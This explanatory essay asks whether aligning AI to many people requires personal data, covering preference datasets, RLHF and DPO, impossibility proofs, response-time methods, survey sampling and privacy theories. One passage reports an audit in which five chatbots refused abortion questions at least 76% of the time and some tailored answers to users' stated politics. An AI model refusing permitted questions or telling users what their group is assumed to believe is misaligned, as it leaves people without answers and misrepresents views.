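# Does aligning AI to everyone require knowing everything about everyone?

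## Preference data and what aligning an AI to many people means

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. For the language models behind chatbots, much of the evidence about what people want comes from preference data, which records which of two or more AI responses a person prefers, sometimes with the person's reasons or facts about the person. For example, a chatbot might offer two replies to someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss", one beginning "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength" and the other "Remember that healing takes time". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how two groups of users can want different things from the same product. A person who clicks on the first reply gives the developer a training example and also reveals something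 about their religion.

An AI meant to serve everyone has to learn from a great many such choices. Fitting it more closely to each person would seem to require its developers to know more about that person. Whether it does depends on what "aligned to everyone" means and what counts as knowing.

### From a click to a trained model

An entry in a preference dataset usually has three parts: a prompt, the response a person preferred and the one they rejected. Developers have a language model write the candidate responses, then ask paid annotators or ordinary users to choose between them. Some researchers collect ratings instead. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants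 could not see. Researchers can turn any two scores for the same prompt into a comparison by treating the reply with the higher score as the preferred one.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

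P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%, so the curve is S-shaped. A reward model is trained on preference data to produce these scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under the formula. If 70 of 100 people pick the spiritual reply over the secular one, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The reward model also has to score replies that nobody has rated, by generalising from those that people did rate.

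In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step can make the chatbot give a response almost every time even if only a modest majority prefers it. In the idealised case, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the chatbot initially gives the spiritual and the secular reply equally often. After training with β at 1, it gives the spiritual reply 70% of the time, matching the share of the hundred people who preferred it. With β at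 5, it gives the spiritual reply almost 99% of the time, so the 30 people who wanted the secular reply hardly ever see it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the chatbot is to give it now than at the start, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two responses' scores.

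Neither method requires knowing who the 30 were or whether they had anything in common. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the usual assumption is that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared judgement. That is reasonable when the question is which of two sums is correct, but much less so when it is about grief or abortion. Work on pluralistic alignment instead starts from the view that disagreement between people is something to represent.

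PRISM provides a rough check on which view fits. In 44 cases, the same person rated identical replies to a prompt, and the scores differed by 5.8 points on average. In 40 cases, different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, and the average difference was 35.4 points. Carelessness with the slider therefore explains little of the spread, although the comparison somewhat overstates how consistent raters are, because the identical replies nearly always answered a single prompt, which made them easy to score consistently.

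People's ratings reflect their tastes and how they tend to use the rating slider, as well as their beliefs. Three participants who had only said hello scored the same polite greeting 24, 100 and 1. Three others asked "Does God exist?", received the one-word reply "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17, but we can't infer from those scores alone that one was a believer and two were atheists.

A choice between openly partisan options reveals more about the person choosing. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, those rates would mean that 85% of the people who chose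 the right-leaning chatbot were conservative and 71% of those who chose the left-leaning one were liberal. One such choice is a fair hint of a person's politics, and a hundred choices known to come from the same person would be much stronger evidence.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that leaked preferences on political or ethical prompts could expose people to harassment or to discrimination at work. They propose a relative of differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record matters much. Their method hides which response a person preferred but treats the text of the prompt and responses as public. This suits datasets built from public posts but is a poor fit for live conversations, where the prompt can reveal more than the preference. One PRISM participant, for example, asked whether needing an abortion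 made them a bad person.

Preference data can also miss what people want because they can only choose among the replies on offer, which is a separate problem from not knowing enough about them. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries replies picked to span a range of values, and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote in answer to the same prompts. In English, the models clustered at the secular and self-expressive end of the range, where they matched only 41% of people's preferences. A religious believer who sees four secular replies will still pick one, and will then be recorded as preferring a secular reply. Only 15% of sets of four replies sampled in the ordinary way contained one expressing traditional values. That rose to 60% when the researchers told a model to write four responses representing diverse values, without giving it any extra facts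 about users.

### Three things "aligned to everyone" can mean

A developer who wants to align an AI to everyone could be aiming at any of three targets:

- one default behaviour, the same for every user and chosen with all of them in view;
- several behaviours for different groups, such as a spiritual way of answering the bereaved for one community and a secular way for another;
- a behaviour adapted to each user, which is personalisation.

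A single default model will leave many people preferring another. In the American part of PRISM, the model that people chose most often won 45% of the time when it appeared beside three randomly drawn rivals. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the rivals most of the time. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and full freedom in setting scores, the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count from voting theory, and it tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others detest.

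But a default can express more than one opinion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, separate the objective (what the model should do with disagreement) from whose preferences define success. Asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a model could set out the range of positions that people actually support. It could answer faithfully from a stated standpoint, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Or, over many conversations, it could give each answer as often as the population would. Each of these objectives still requires specifying whose preferences define success, and the survey distinguishes whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups.

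The choice matters because a model can predict a population's overall preferences correctly while being wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% support overall but misses each group's figure by 60 percentage points. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a good overall match doesn't prove that a model serves each group.

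Some chatbots already behave differently towards different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put abortion questions to six systems while varying the user's political identity. Five of them refused at least 76% of the time. When DeepSeek did answer, it gave liberal answers to everyone except strong conservatives, who got strongly anti-abortion ones. GPT gave strongly liberal users highly pro-abortion answers, and its answers to strong conservatives split between liberal, neutral and conservative positions. Both systems adapted to the user, but it is unclear whether this counts as alignment. Wu and Bodhwani insist that when naming a group changes a model's answers, this does not show that the new answers match the views of the group's members. They may match a stereotype instead, and only a comparison with answers from actual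 members can show which.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that personalisation is now a standard feature of chatbots, usually done by adding facts about the user to the model's instructions. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it, because a system can predict one person's preferences well without accurately representing a population's disagreements, and vice versa.

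All of this assumes that an AI should be aligned to preferences, which is open to dispute. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A click is evidence of a revealed preference, one shown by what a person chooses. People can choose badly or on poor information, so no number of clicks can establish what an AI ought to do. Gabriel sees the central task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Other proposals also go beyond clicks, including coherent extrapolated volition (acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought further) and assistance games, in which a machine works out a person's goals partly from what the person does.

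### Three levels of knowing

The least a developer can know is a total for a population, such as that 70 of 100 people preferred the spiritual reply. The developer can compute this from anonymous answers, meaning answers stored so that nobody can tell which ones came from the same person. If each answer has a label such as a country or a religion, the developer can also compute totals for groups. As the groups get narrower, each total covers fewer people, and a total for a group of one is information about an individual.

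Linked answers are two or more answers known to come from the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is. A developer with linked answers can see that the person who preferred the spiritual reply also preferred a cautious answer about abortion. PRISM links answers by attaching every rating to a pseudonymous identifier.

A profile is a lasting record of many facts or inferences about one person, and it is most revealing when it includes the person's name. A developer with a named profile knows, for example, that a particular customer is religious, recently bereaved and uneasy about abortion.

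Real datasets do not always fit neatly into one level. PRISM contains no names, but beside each identifier it lists the participant's age, religion, country of birth and a short statement of personal values. Kirk and colleagues' terms forbid attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Two years later, they brought 530 of the participants back for PRISM-X and, with the participants' consent, matched them to their old ratings. The identifiers can therefore still be linked to people, even if readers of the dataset cannot make that link.

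The answer to the title question depends on what the AI is being aligned to and how much is known about people. Whether population totals are enough to choose a decent default is a separate question from whether answers linked to the same person but not to a name are enough to adapt to a single user.

### Two meanings of privacy

How much any of this intrudes on people depends on what privacy is. In one long-standing definition, the legal philosopher Charles Fried called it "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). By this definition, a user who understands what a chatbot company will do with a click, and freely agrees, has lost no privacy. But somebody who agrees to share feedback on two replies may not realize that it also reveals their religion.

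Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics at Cornell Tech, proposed another answer in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under contextual integrity, information may flow freely as long as the flow matches what people expect in the setting where they shared it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. When the bereaved user clicks, the user is both subject and sender, the chatbot company is the recipient, and the condition might be that the company uses the click to improve the chatbot. If the company passes the click to an employer, the flow is suspect because the recipient has changed, even if the terms of service allow it. Nissenbaum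 gives the hypothetical example of the US Census Bureau sharing raw data with the immigration service.

A flow of information can satisfy either definition while violating the other. Consent satisfies the control view, but for Nissenbaum it is one possible condition among many, and a flow that breaks the norms of its setting can be wrong even if the person consented. A doctor who reports an infectious disease against the patient's wishes takes away the patient's control, but may be doing exactly what the purposes of medicine require. Under contextual integrity, one presumes in favour of established norms and then weighs them against the interests of those affected, wider moral values and the purposes of the setting, so expectations alone do not settle whether a flow is appropriate.

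The theory is hard to apply to new technology, which has few established norms to breach. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, says that analysts therefore look for an older setting that resembles the new one, as they once compared search engines with public libraries. A chatbot that a user tells about a death in the family might resemble a friend, a counsellor or a customer feedback form, and each comparison permits different uses of what the user said. Diamantis expects this freedom to choose a comparison to favour corporations in court, because they can pay for more sophisticated arguments. This is a prediction about judges rather than a finding from cases, but it applies to chatbots more than to most products because the companies would be arguing about a setting they built themselves.

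Nissenbaum sees a further difficulty when people infer sensitive facts from more ordinary data. The norms that govern the ordinary data may not be adequate for what analysts infer from it, and the rawest data, such as mouse clicks, seem to have no meaning on which to base a norm. A click in a preference dataset reveals more, because the dataset stores it with the text of both replies.

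## What anonymous answers can and cannot reveal

If a developer strips every identifier from its preference data and keeps only the choices, it can still estimate what share of people prefer each of two replies, and more answers make that estimate more precise. But the share doesn't determine how strongly people prefer one reply to the other on average, which a developer choosing one default for everyone usually wants to know. This problem is separate from the errors caused by asking too few people or an unrepresentative group, and it remains even with unlimited answers from a perfect sample.

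### Populations that look alike

Suppose one third of people prefer reply A to reply B by 4 units on the Bradley–Terry score scale, while the other two thirds prefer B by 1.05 units. Under this model, someone in the smaller group chooses A 98.2% of the time, and someone in the larger group does so 25.9% of the time. A's overall share is therefore (1/3 × 0.982) + (2/3 × 0.259), or 50%.

A population in which nobody has any preference also splits 50–50. Yet the population with divided preferences favours A by an average of (4 − 2 × 1.05)/3, or about 0.63 units, while the indifferent population favours neither reply. If each answer comes from a different, unidentified person, the developer cannot tell the two populations apart, however many answers it collects.

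The chance that a person chooses A follows an S-shaped curve as their lead for A grows. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to that chance, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. A strong preference therefore moves the total little more than a moderate one does.

Suppose the developer asks each person twice and keeps the two answers together. If people's first answers don't influence their second, 25% of the indifferent population will choose A both times. In the split population, (1/3 × 0.982²) + (2/3 × 0.259²), or about 37%, will do so, so linking just two answers from each person is enough to tell the populations apart.

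It isn't always enough to find the average, however. In a mirror image of the split population, one third prefer B by 4 units and two thirds prefer A by 1.05. The share choosing A twice is the same, but the average now favours B. A third linked answer separates them:

| Population | Average lead of A | Choose A once | Choose A twice out of two | Choose A three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
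| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| One third prefer A by 4, two thirds prefer B by 1.05 | +0.63 | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| One third prefer B by 4, two thirds prefer A by 1.05 | −0.63 | 50% | 37% | 27% |

If a population has two groups, three linked answers per person are in principle enough to work out each group's size and preferences. More groups require more answers.

Anonymous answers hide the majority's preference as well as the average, so they would still fall short if the majority were the better target. Two thirds of the split population lean towards B, but the developer sees 50% rather than 67%. A more serious objection to using the average is that the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency. Someone with a mild but unwavering preference for A gets the same lead of 4 as someone who cares passionately, so an average of leads measures how much people care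 only if consistency is a good guide to it.

### The impossibility results

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that the problem is general. It divides the population into types of user, gives each type its own scores for the possible replies, and examines what a developer can learn about the average score across types.

Shirali and colleagues choose the average partly because a person's choices reveal the differences between their scores but not the absolute level of any score. A rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off type" depends on the levels, so it can produce different answers for two sets of scores that fit the same choices. They show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores avoid this problem. Weighting people equally is the natural choice, though they acknowledge that a policymaker might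 give disadvantaged people more weight.

Proposition 5.1 in Halpern and colleagues' paper states that, with at least two possible replies and two types of user, no method can learn how the replies rank by average score without information about the annotators. This holds for any model in which the chance of choosing a reply changes continuously with the scores, including Bradley–Terry. Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem to the curved relationship between scores and choices. If the chance of choosing reply A over reply B rose in a straight line with A's lead in score, the average chance would reveal the average lead.

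The error depends on how much people's leads vary, so an estimate of that variance would allow an approximate correction. Proposition 5.2 rules this out for anonymous data, at least for M-estimators. These methods fit a model by minimising its average penalty over the data points, as most practical machine learning does.

### What standard training learns instead

Standard training instead ranks replies by their Borda count, the rate at which they beat random alternatives. Shirali and colleagues show that this holds for both DPO and reward models. The Borda count agrees with the average score when everyone has the same preferences, but can diverge from it otherwise.

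The Borda count can favour a compromise that nobody likes much over options with higher average ratings. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user, who rate summaries of different lengths. The first type gives long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths and so have the highest Borda count.

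The result also depends on how often the developer compares each reply. Suppose two equally common types of people score replies X, Y and Z. One type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average. If Z makes up 2% of the replies drawn for comparison, DPO favours Y, but if Z makes up 4%, it favours X. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

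To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They estimated scores for each answer option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated Borda rankings under different ways of sampling the options. The ranking could change on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option could change on 136. For half of the questions where the ranking could change, shifting 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change it. On a question about considering an electric car, the Borda count with even sampling ranked the third of four options first, although none of the three groups did. The respondents never compared pairs of options, so this is a simulation built on real opinions. It also treats everyone with the same political leaning as alike, leaving out most of the ways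 people differ.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias in terms of how much each person's views count. Under a simplifying assumption about how replies differ, standard training weights each person by the variance of their choices. People who are nearly certain which reply they want make choices with little variance, so their views get little weight. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by a larger amount. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however intensely the 30% dislike it.

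### How far the trained model can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could have given people to the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

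Their analysis puts each person's utility for a reply between 0 and 1. Before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, it multiplies the difference in utility by a number, k, which sets how reliably people choose the reply they prefer. With k at 5, someone with the largest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

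(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many possible replies. That is about 2.5 for k = 5 and about 5 for k = 10.

A version of their construction with round numbers shows why. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. With k at 5, however, people's choices between any two replies split almost exactly 50–50, and adjusting the group sizes slightly makes the split exact. A developer could then only guess which reply is the special one.

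For large k, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this unavoidable minimum, even when training can move the chatbot any distance from its starting behaviour. When that movement is limited, their distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It trains the chatbot towards a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. This method needs no extra information about people, so part of the loss under RLHF and DPO comes from the training method rather than from anonymity.

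These are worst cases, built to be as bad as possible, and they don't show how much ordinary users lose.

### When anonymous answers are enough

With further assumptions, anonymous answers can be enough. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are spread symmetrically, so that for every person who likes a reply more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under that assumption, the reply that wins most comparisons is also the one people like more on average. Their sign estimator therefore trains the model to match the winner of each comparison and ignore the margin. They tested it on simulated personas calibrated to real people, without forcing the personas' tastes to be symmetric. The trained model disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% under standard training. Symmetry is still a substantial assumption, and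 the split population violates it because a few people hold a strong view on one side and many hold a mild view on the other.

Another assumption is that all of a person's choices follow from the same tastes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each reply by a list of features and each person by how much they value each feature. In this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the reply with the highest average utility.

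Such structure would help, for example, if people also compared replies that differ in the same way as A and B but only a tenth as much. In the split population, the leads would shrink to 0.4 and 0.105, where the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight. The milder version of A would then win 51.5% of comparisons, which correctly shows that the average preference favours it. But detecting such a small advantage takes thousands of answers, and this method works only if people's preferences shrink in proportion to the difference between the replies.

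Even in Ge and colleagues' model, one answer per person cannot show how unequally people benefit. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one reply worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer concerned about inequality would prefer the first. Ge and colleagues prove that in their model, two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison, are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes and so tell these replies apart.

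### Linking answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers to improve DPO. The developer collects two comparisons from each person, possibly on different prompts, and trains a second model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. This model then estimates how likely someone is to choose A over B twice. In the split population that probability is 37%, compared with 25% if everyone had a 50% chance of choosing A. The excess of 12 percentage points measures how much people differ. The developer uses Lemma 5.3 to convert it into an estimate of how much people's leads vary, then uses that estimate to correct the training formula.

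This link doesn't require a name, age, religion or third answer. But the correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as preferences spread out. In the split population, the variance of the leads is 5.7, but the lemma's formula gives about 2.3 even with the correct average. Two answers to a single question also can't distinguish that population from its mirror image. In a small simulation with three types of user, Shirali and colleagues found that DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the replies with the highest average score.

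They also consider a developer with far more information, who can put every comparison to a representative of every type. This developer can calculate the average lead exactly from how often the representatives all give the same answer. Suppose the developer asks one person from the smaller group in the split population and two from the larger. All three choose A 6.6% of the time, and all three choose B 1.0% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 1.9, which is the sum of the three leads (4 − 1.05 − 1.05). Dividing by three gives the correct average, 0.63.

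The drawback is that the developer throws away the 92% of cases in which the three disagree. Theorem 6.2 shows that, with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, must discard such cases to reliably arrive at the right answer. With ten types who were all indifferent, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous. A developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but that requires training and storing more models and knowing which type each annotator belongs to.

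Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. They invented three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and relabelled a public preference dataset to match. A reward model trained in the standard way on anonymous answers agreed with the average preference on 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous answers agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew new simulated answers until all three types agreed, so the test shows the benefit of full information but not the effect of losing data when answers are discarded. Real disagreements are also more complicated than a preference for length. Still, knowing everyone's type improved agreement by only 4.3 percentage points for both methods, so anonymous answers had already provided most of the necessary information.

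Recording which answers came from the same person helps only if the training method uses that information. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per person, their minimum distortion still applies to any rule that gives little weight to a reply that loses to every other reply. RLHF and Nash learning are both such rules.

### Response times in place of links

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each person takes to choose between two options. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one option, and then chooses that option. The evidence drifts towards the option the person prefers, and drifts faster the stronger the preference. The model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry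 formula exactly, but response times give additional information about the strength of preferences, because people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly.

In the split population, the model predicts that people who choose A take on average 37% less time than an indifferent person would, while those who choose B take only 9% less. The gap arises because most of the people who choose A belong to the third who strongly prefer it. The indifferent population would show no gap, and the mirror-image population would show the reverse. One timed answer per person is therefore enough to tell the three populations apart, without any link between answers.

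Echenique and colleagues use each response time to estimate how strongly that person prefers one option, with the estimate positive or negative depending on which option they chose. Individual estimates are very noisy, but their average converges on the population's average preference, even if each person answers only once. If the model's assumptions hold, this method reduces the distortion to 1.

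The researchers tested the response-time method on an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. As a benchmark, they estimated each participant's preferences separately and averaged them. They then ignored who had made each choice and tried to recover that average from samples of the pooled data. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the benchmark, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The standard method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so the improvement was small. The choices also involved only two features, money and delay, whereas chatbot replies can differ in many ways and take time to read.

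The method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence they need before choosing. This seems doubtful for annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistical problems, lists attention and consistency among the ways they differ. A hasty annotator with a low threshold could look like somebody with strong convictions. Echenique and colleagues show that, when thresholds vary, their estimate of the common threshold converges to the lowest threshold in the population. The error is small if thresholds are close together. Otherwise, they suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observed group, such as people who share a task or a demographic pool. Grouping people by demographics would require some of the personal information that response times were meant to make unnecessary.

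### Whether timing is a privacy cost

Echenique and colleagues describe response times as essentially free to record and as requiring no tracking of users, though standard preference datasets don't yet include them. Recording the time reveals more than the answer alone, even though the method never needs to know that two answers came from the same person. A person who instantly prefers an anti-abortion reply has disclosed more than one who chooses it after a long hesitation. If someone later identifies who gave the answer, they learn both what that person's view is and how firmly the person holds it.

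People who click a feedback button may not realise that they are sharing their hesitation as well as their choice. Under the control view of privacy, a developer would need to tell them. Under contextual integrity, it would also matter whether people expect the button to measure how sure they are.

Some of the risk depends on how the developer stores response times. The method needs the number of seconds between seeing the replies and choosing, but not the date or time of day. Exact clock times could let somebody link anonymous answers from the same session. Rounding the durations would reveal less, but it would blur the fastest answers most, and the estimate of the threshold depends heavily on those.

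### What disagreement means

So far the aim has been to find an average, but a developer also has to decide what to do when people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for a 50–50 split between replies A and B. Everyone might be choosing at random. Half might consistently prefer A and half B. Or nobody might think either reply is better, but the interface forces them to pick one. The first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalising the chatbot, and the third for asking a better question.

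Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. In their model, the amount of lasting disagreement is twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the split population, these rates are 50% and 27%. PRISM's ratings showed the same kind of gap.

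A "neither" button shows how many people have no preference, without linking anyone's answers. Distinguishing all three explanations requires both the button and repeated questions. The developer can repeat questions to a small subset of people and leave everyone else's answers anonymous. The experiments supporting these results used artificial data that followed the model's assumptions, including that a person's repeated answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. People who remember their first answer would seem more consistent than they are.

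Consistency also doesn't prove that a preference is worth acting on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that how far annotators' answers reflect stable preferences depends on the task, the content and the person, and that the field lacks tools to measure this. Repeating a question can help detect unstable answers, but someone can give the same thoughtless answer twice.

### How thin the link can be

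Unless a developer seeking a fair single default is willing to rely on strong assumptions about how tastes are distributed, it therefore needs a timing signal or a way to link a few answers from the same person, but it does not need a profile of that person. To link two or three answers, it could attach a random code to them, never reuse the code, and delete it after computing the joint totals. The code wouldn't have to connect to an account.

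Anonymous answers can reveal more when the questions are richer. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three replies identifies almost everything about the population's preferences. Someone who picks A from A, B and C prefers A to both B and C, so a single answer links two of that person's preferences. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves a related result for a market with two groups of customers. If people state the point at which two options become equally good to them, a finite number of anonymous answers can reveal what both groups value.

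PRISM goes much further by linking all of a participant's ratings to personal details. Researchers can use those details to study how groups and individuals differ, but a developer who only wanted the average would not need them.

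## Asking a sample of people: surveys and deliberation

The proofs about anonymous and linked answers assume unlimited data from a perfect sample. A real developer can question only some of the people its AI will serve, and must choose whom to ask and what to ask them.

### How many people to ask

Suppose a developer draws n people at random, and a share p of them prefer one reply to another. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is about

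1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 people and an even split, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. If the developer repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true share. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 people give the same precision for Iceland as for the world. Population size matters only when the sample is a large part of the population. In a town of 10,000, asking 1,000 people gives a margin of 2.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

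A worldwide random sample of 1,000 would include about one person in eight million. The developer would learn the overall split to within about three percentage points, and everyone outside the sample would disclose nothing. By asking the same 1,000 people twice and linking each person's answers, the developer could also estimate the share who choose reply A both times to within about three points. That is enough to distinguish the split population, where the share is 37%, from the indifferent population, where it is 25%.

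### What a larger sample cannot fix

The formula holds only if everyone has the same chance of being in the sample. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude, its chatbot. Over a week in December 2025, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. But these people had chosen to use Claude and then to be interviewed, and Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who already found Claude valuable.

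In another survey, Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 Americans from an online panel run by the polling firm YouGov and weighted their answers to match the census. It found that 64% worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 54% of those who used AI at work every day. A survey of only these daily users would therefore underestimate the public's worry by ten points, however many of them it included. Weighting can correct for having too few older people on the panel, but not for unmeasured differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

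Estimates for small groups are also less precise. The survey's margin of error was 0.6 points for the whole country but 9.1 points for Wyoming. In a random sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about ten people, too few to learn much about what the group wants. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, the sample has a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. To get precise results for a small group, a developer can recruit more of its members, but this requires knowing who belongs to it, which is personal information that a total for the whole population doesn't require.

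The form of a question also affects the answers. About 25% of the North Americans in Anthropic's interviews raised jobs or the economy as a concern, compared with the 64% in the American survey. The interviewer asked an open question, while the survey listed 20 possible harms and counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried about each. The two groups also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

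A survey can also leave out the answer that people want. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which asked voters to choose between leaving the European Union and keeping the status quo. Nobody could vote for an intermediate arrangement, even if it would have had more support than either.

Preference datasets have the same weakness, as the shortage of replies expressing traditional values showed. Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM to test whether four common ways of adapting a model, including DPO, could teach it to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original replies, but much better with sets of replies that a single model had written to represent diverse values. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, because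 replies can differ in wording while expressing the same values.

The researchers then used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their tests show that a developer can learn more about its users' values simply by offering them better choices. The tests covered only two broad dimensions of value, so they don't show that the replies cover everything people might want.

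### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

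Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each prompt came with four candidate responses, three written to reflect different realistic opinions and one produced by the model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own criteria.

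OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, which is vague enough to support several readings. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced its reading. That could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. The figure also describes an older version of the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values in October 2026.

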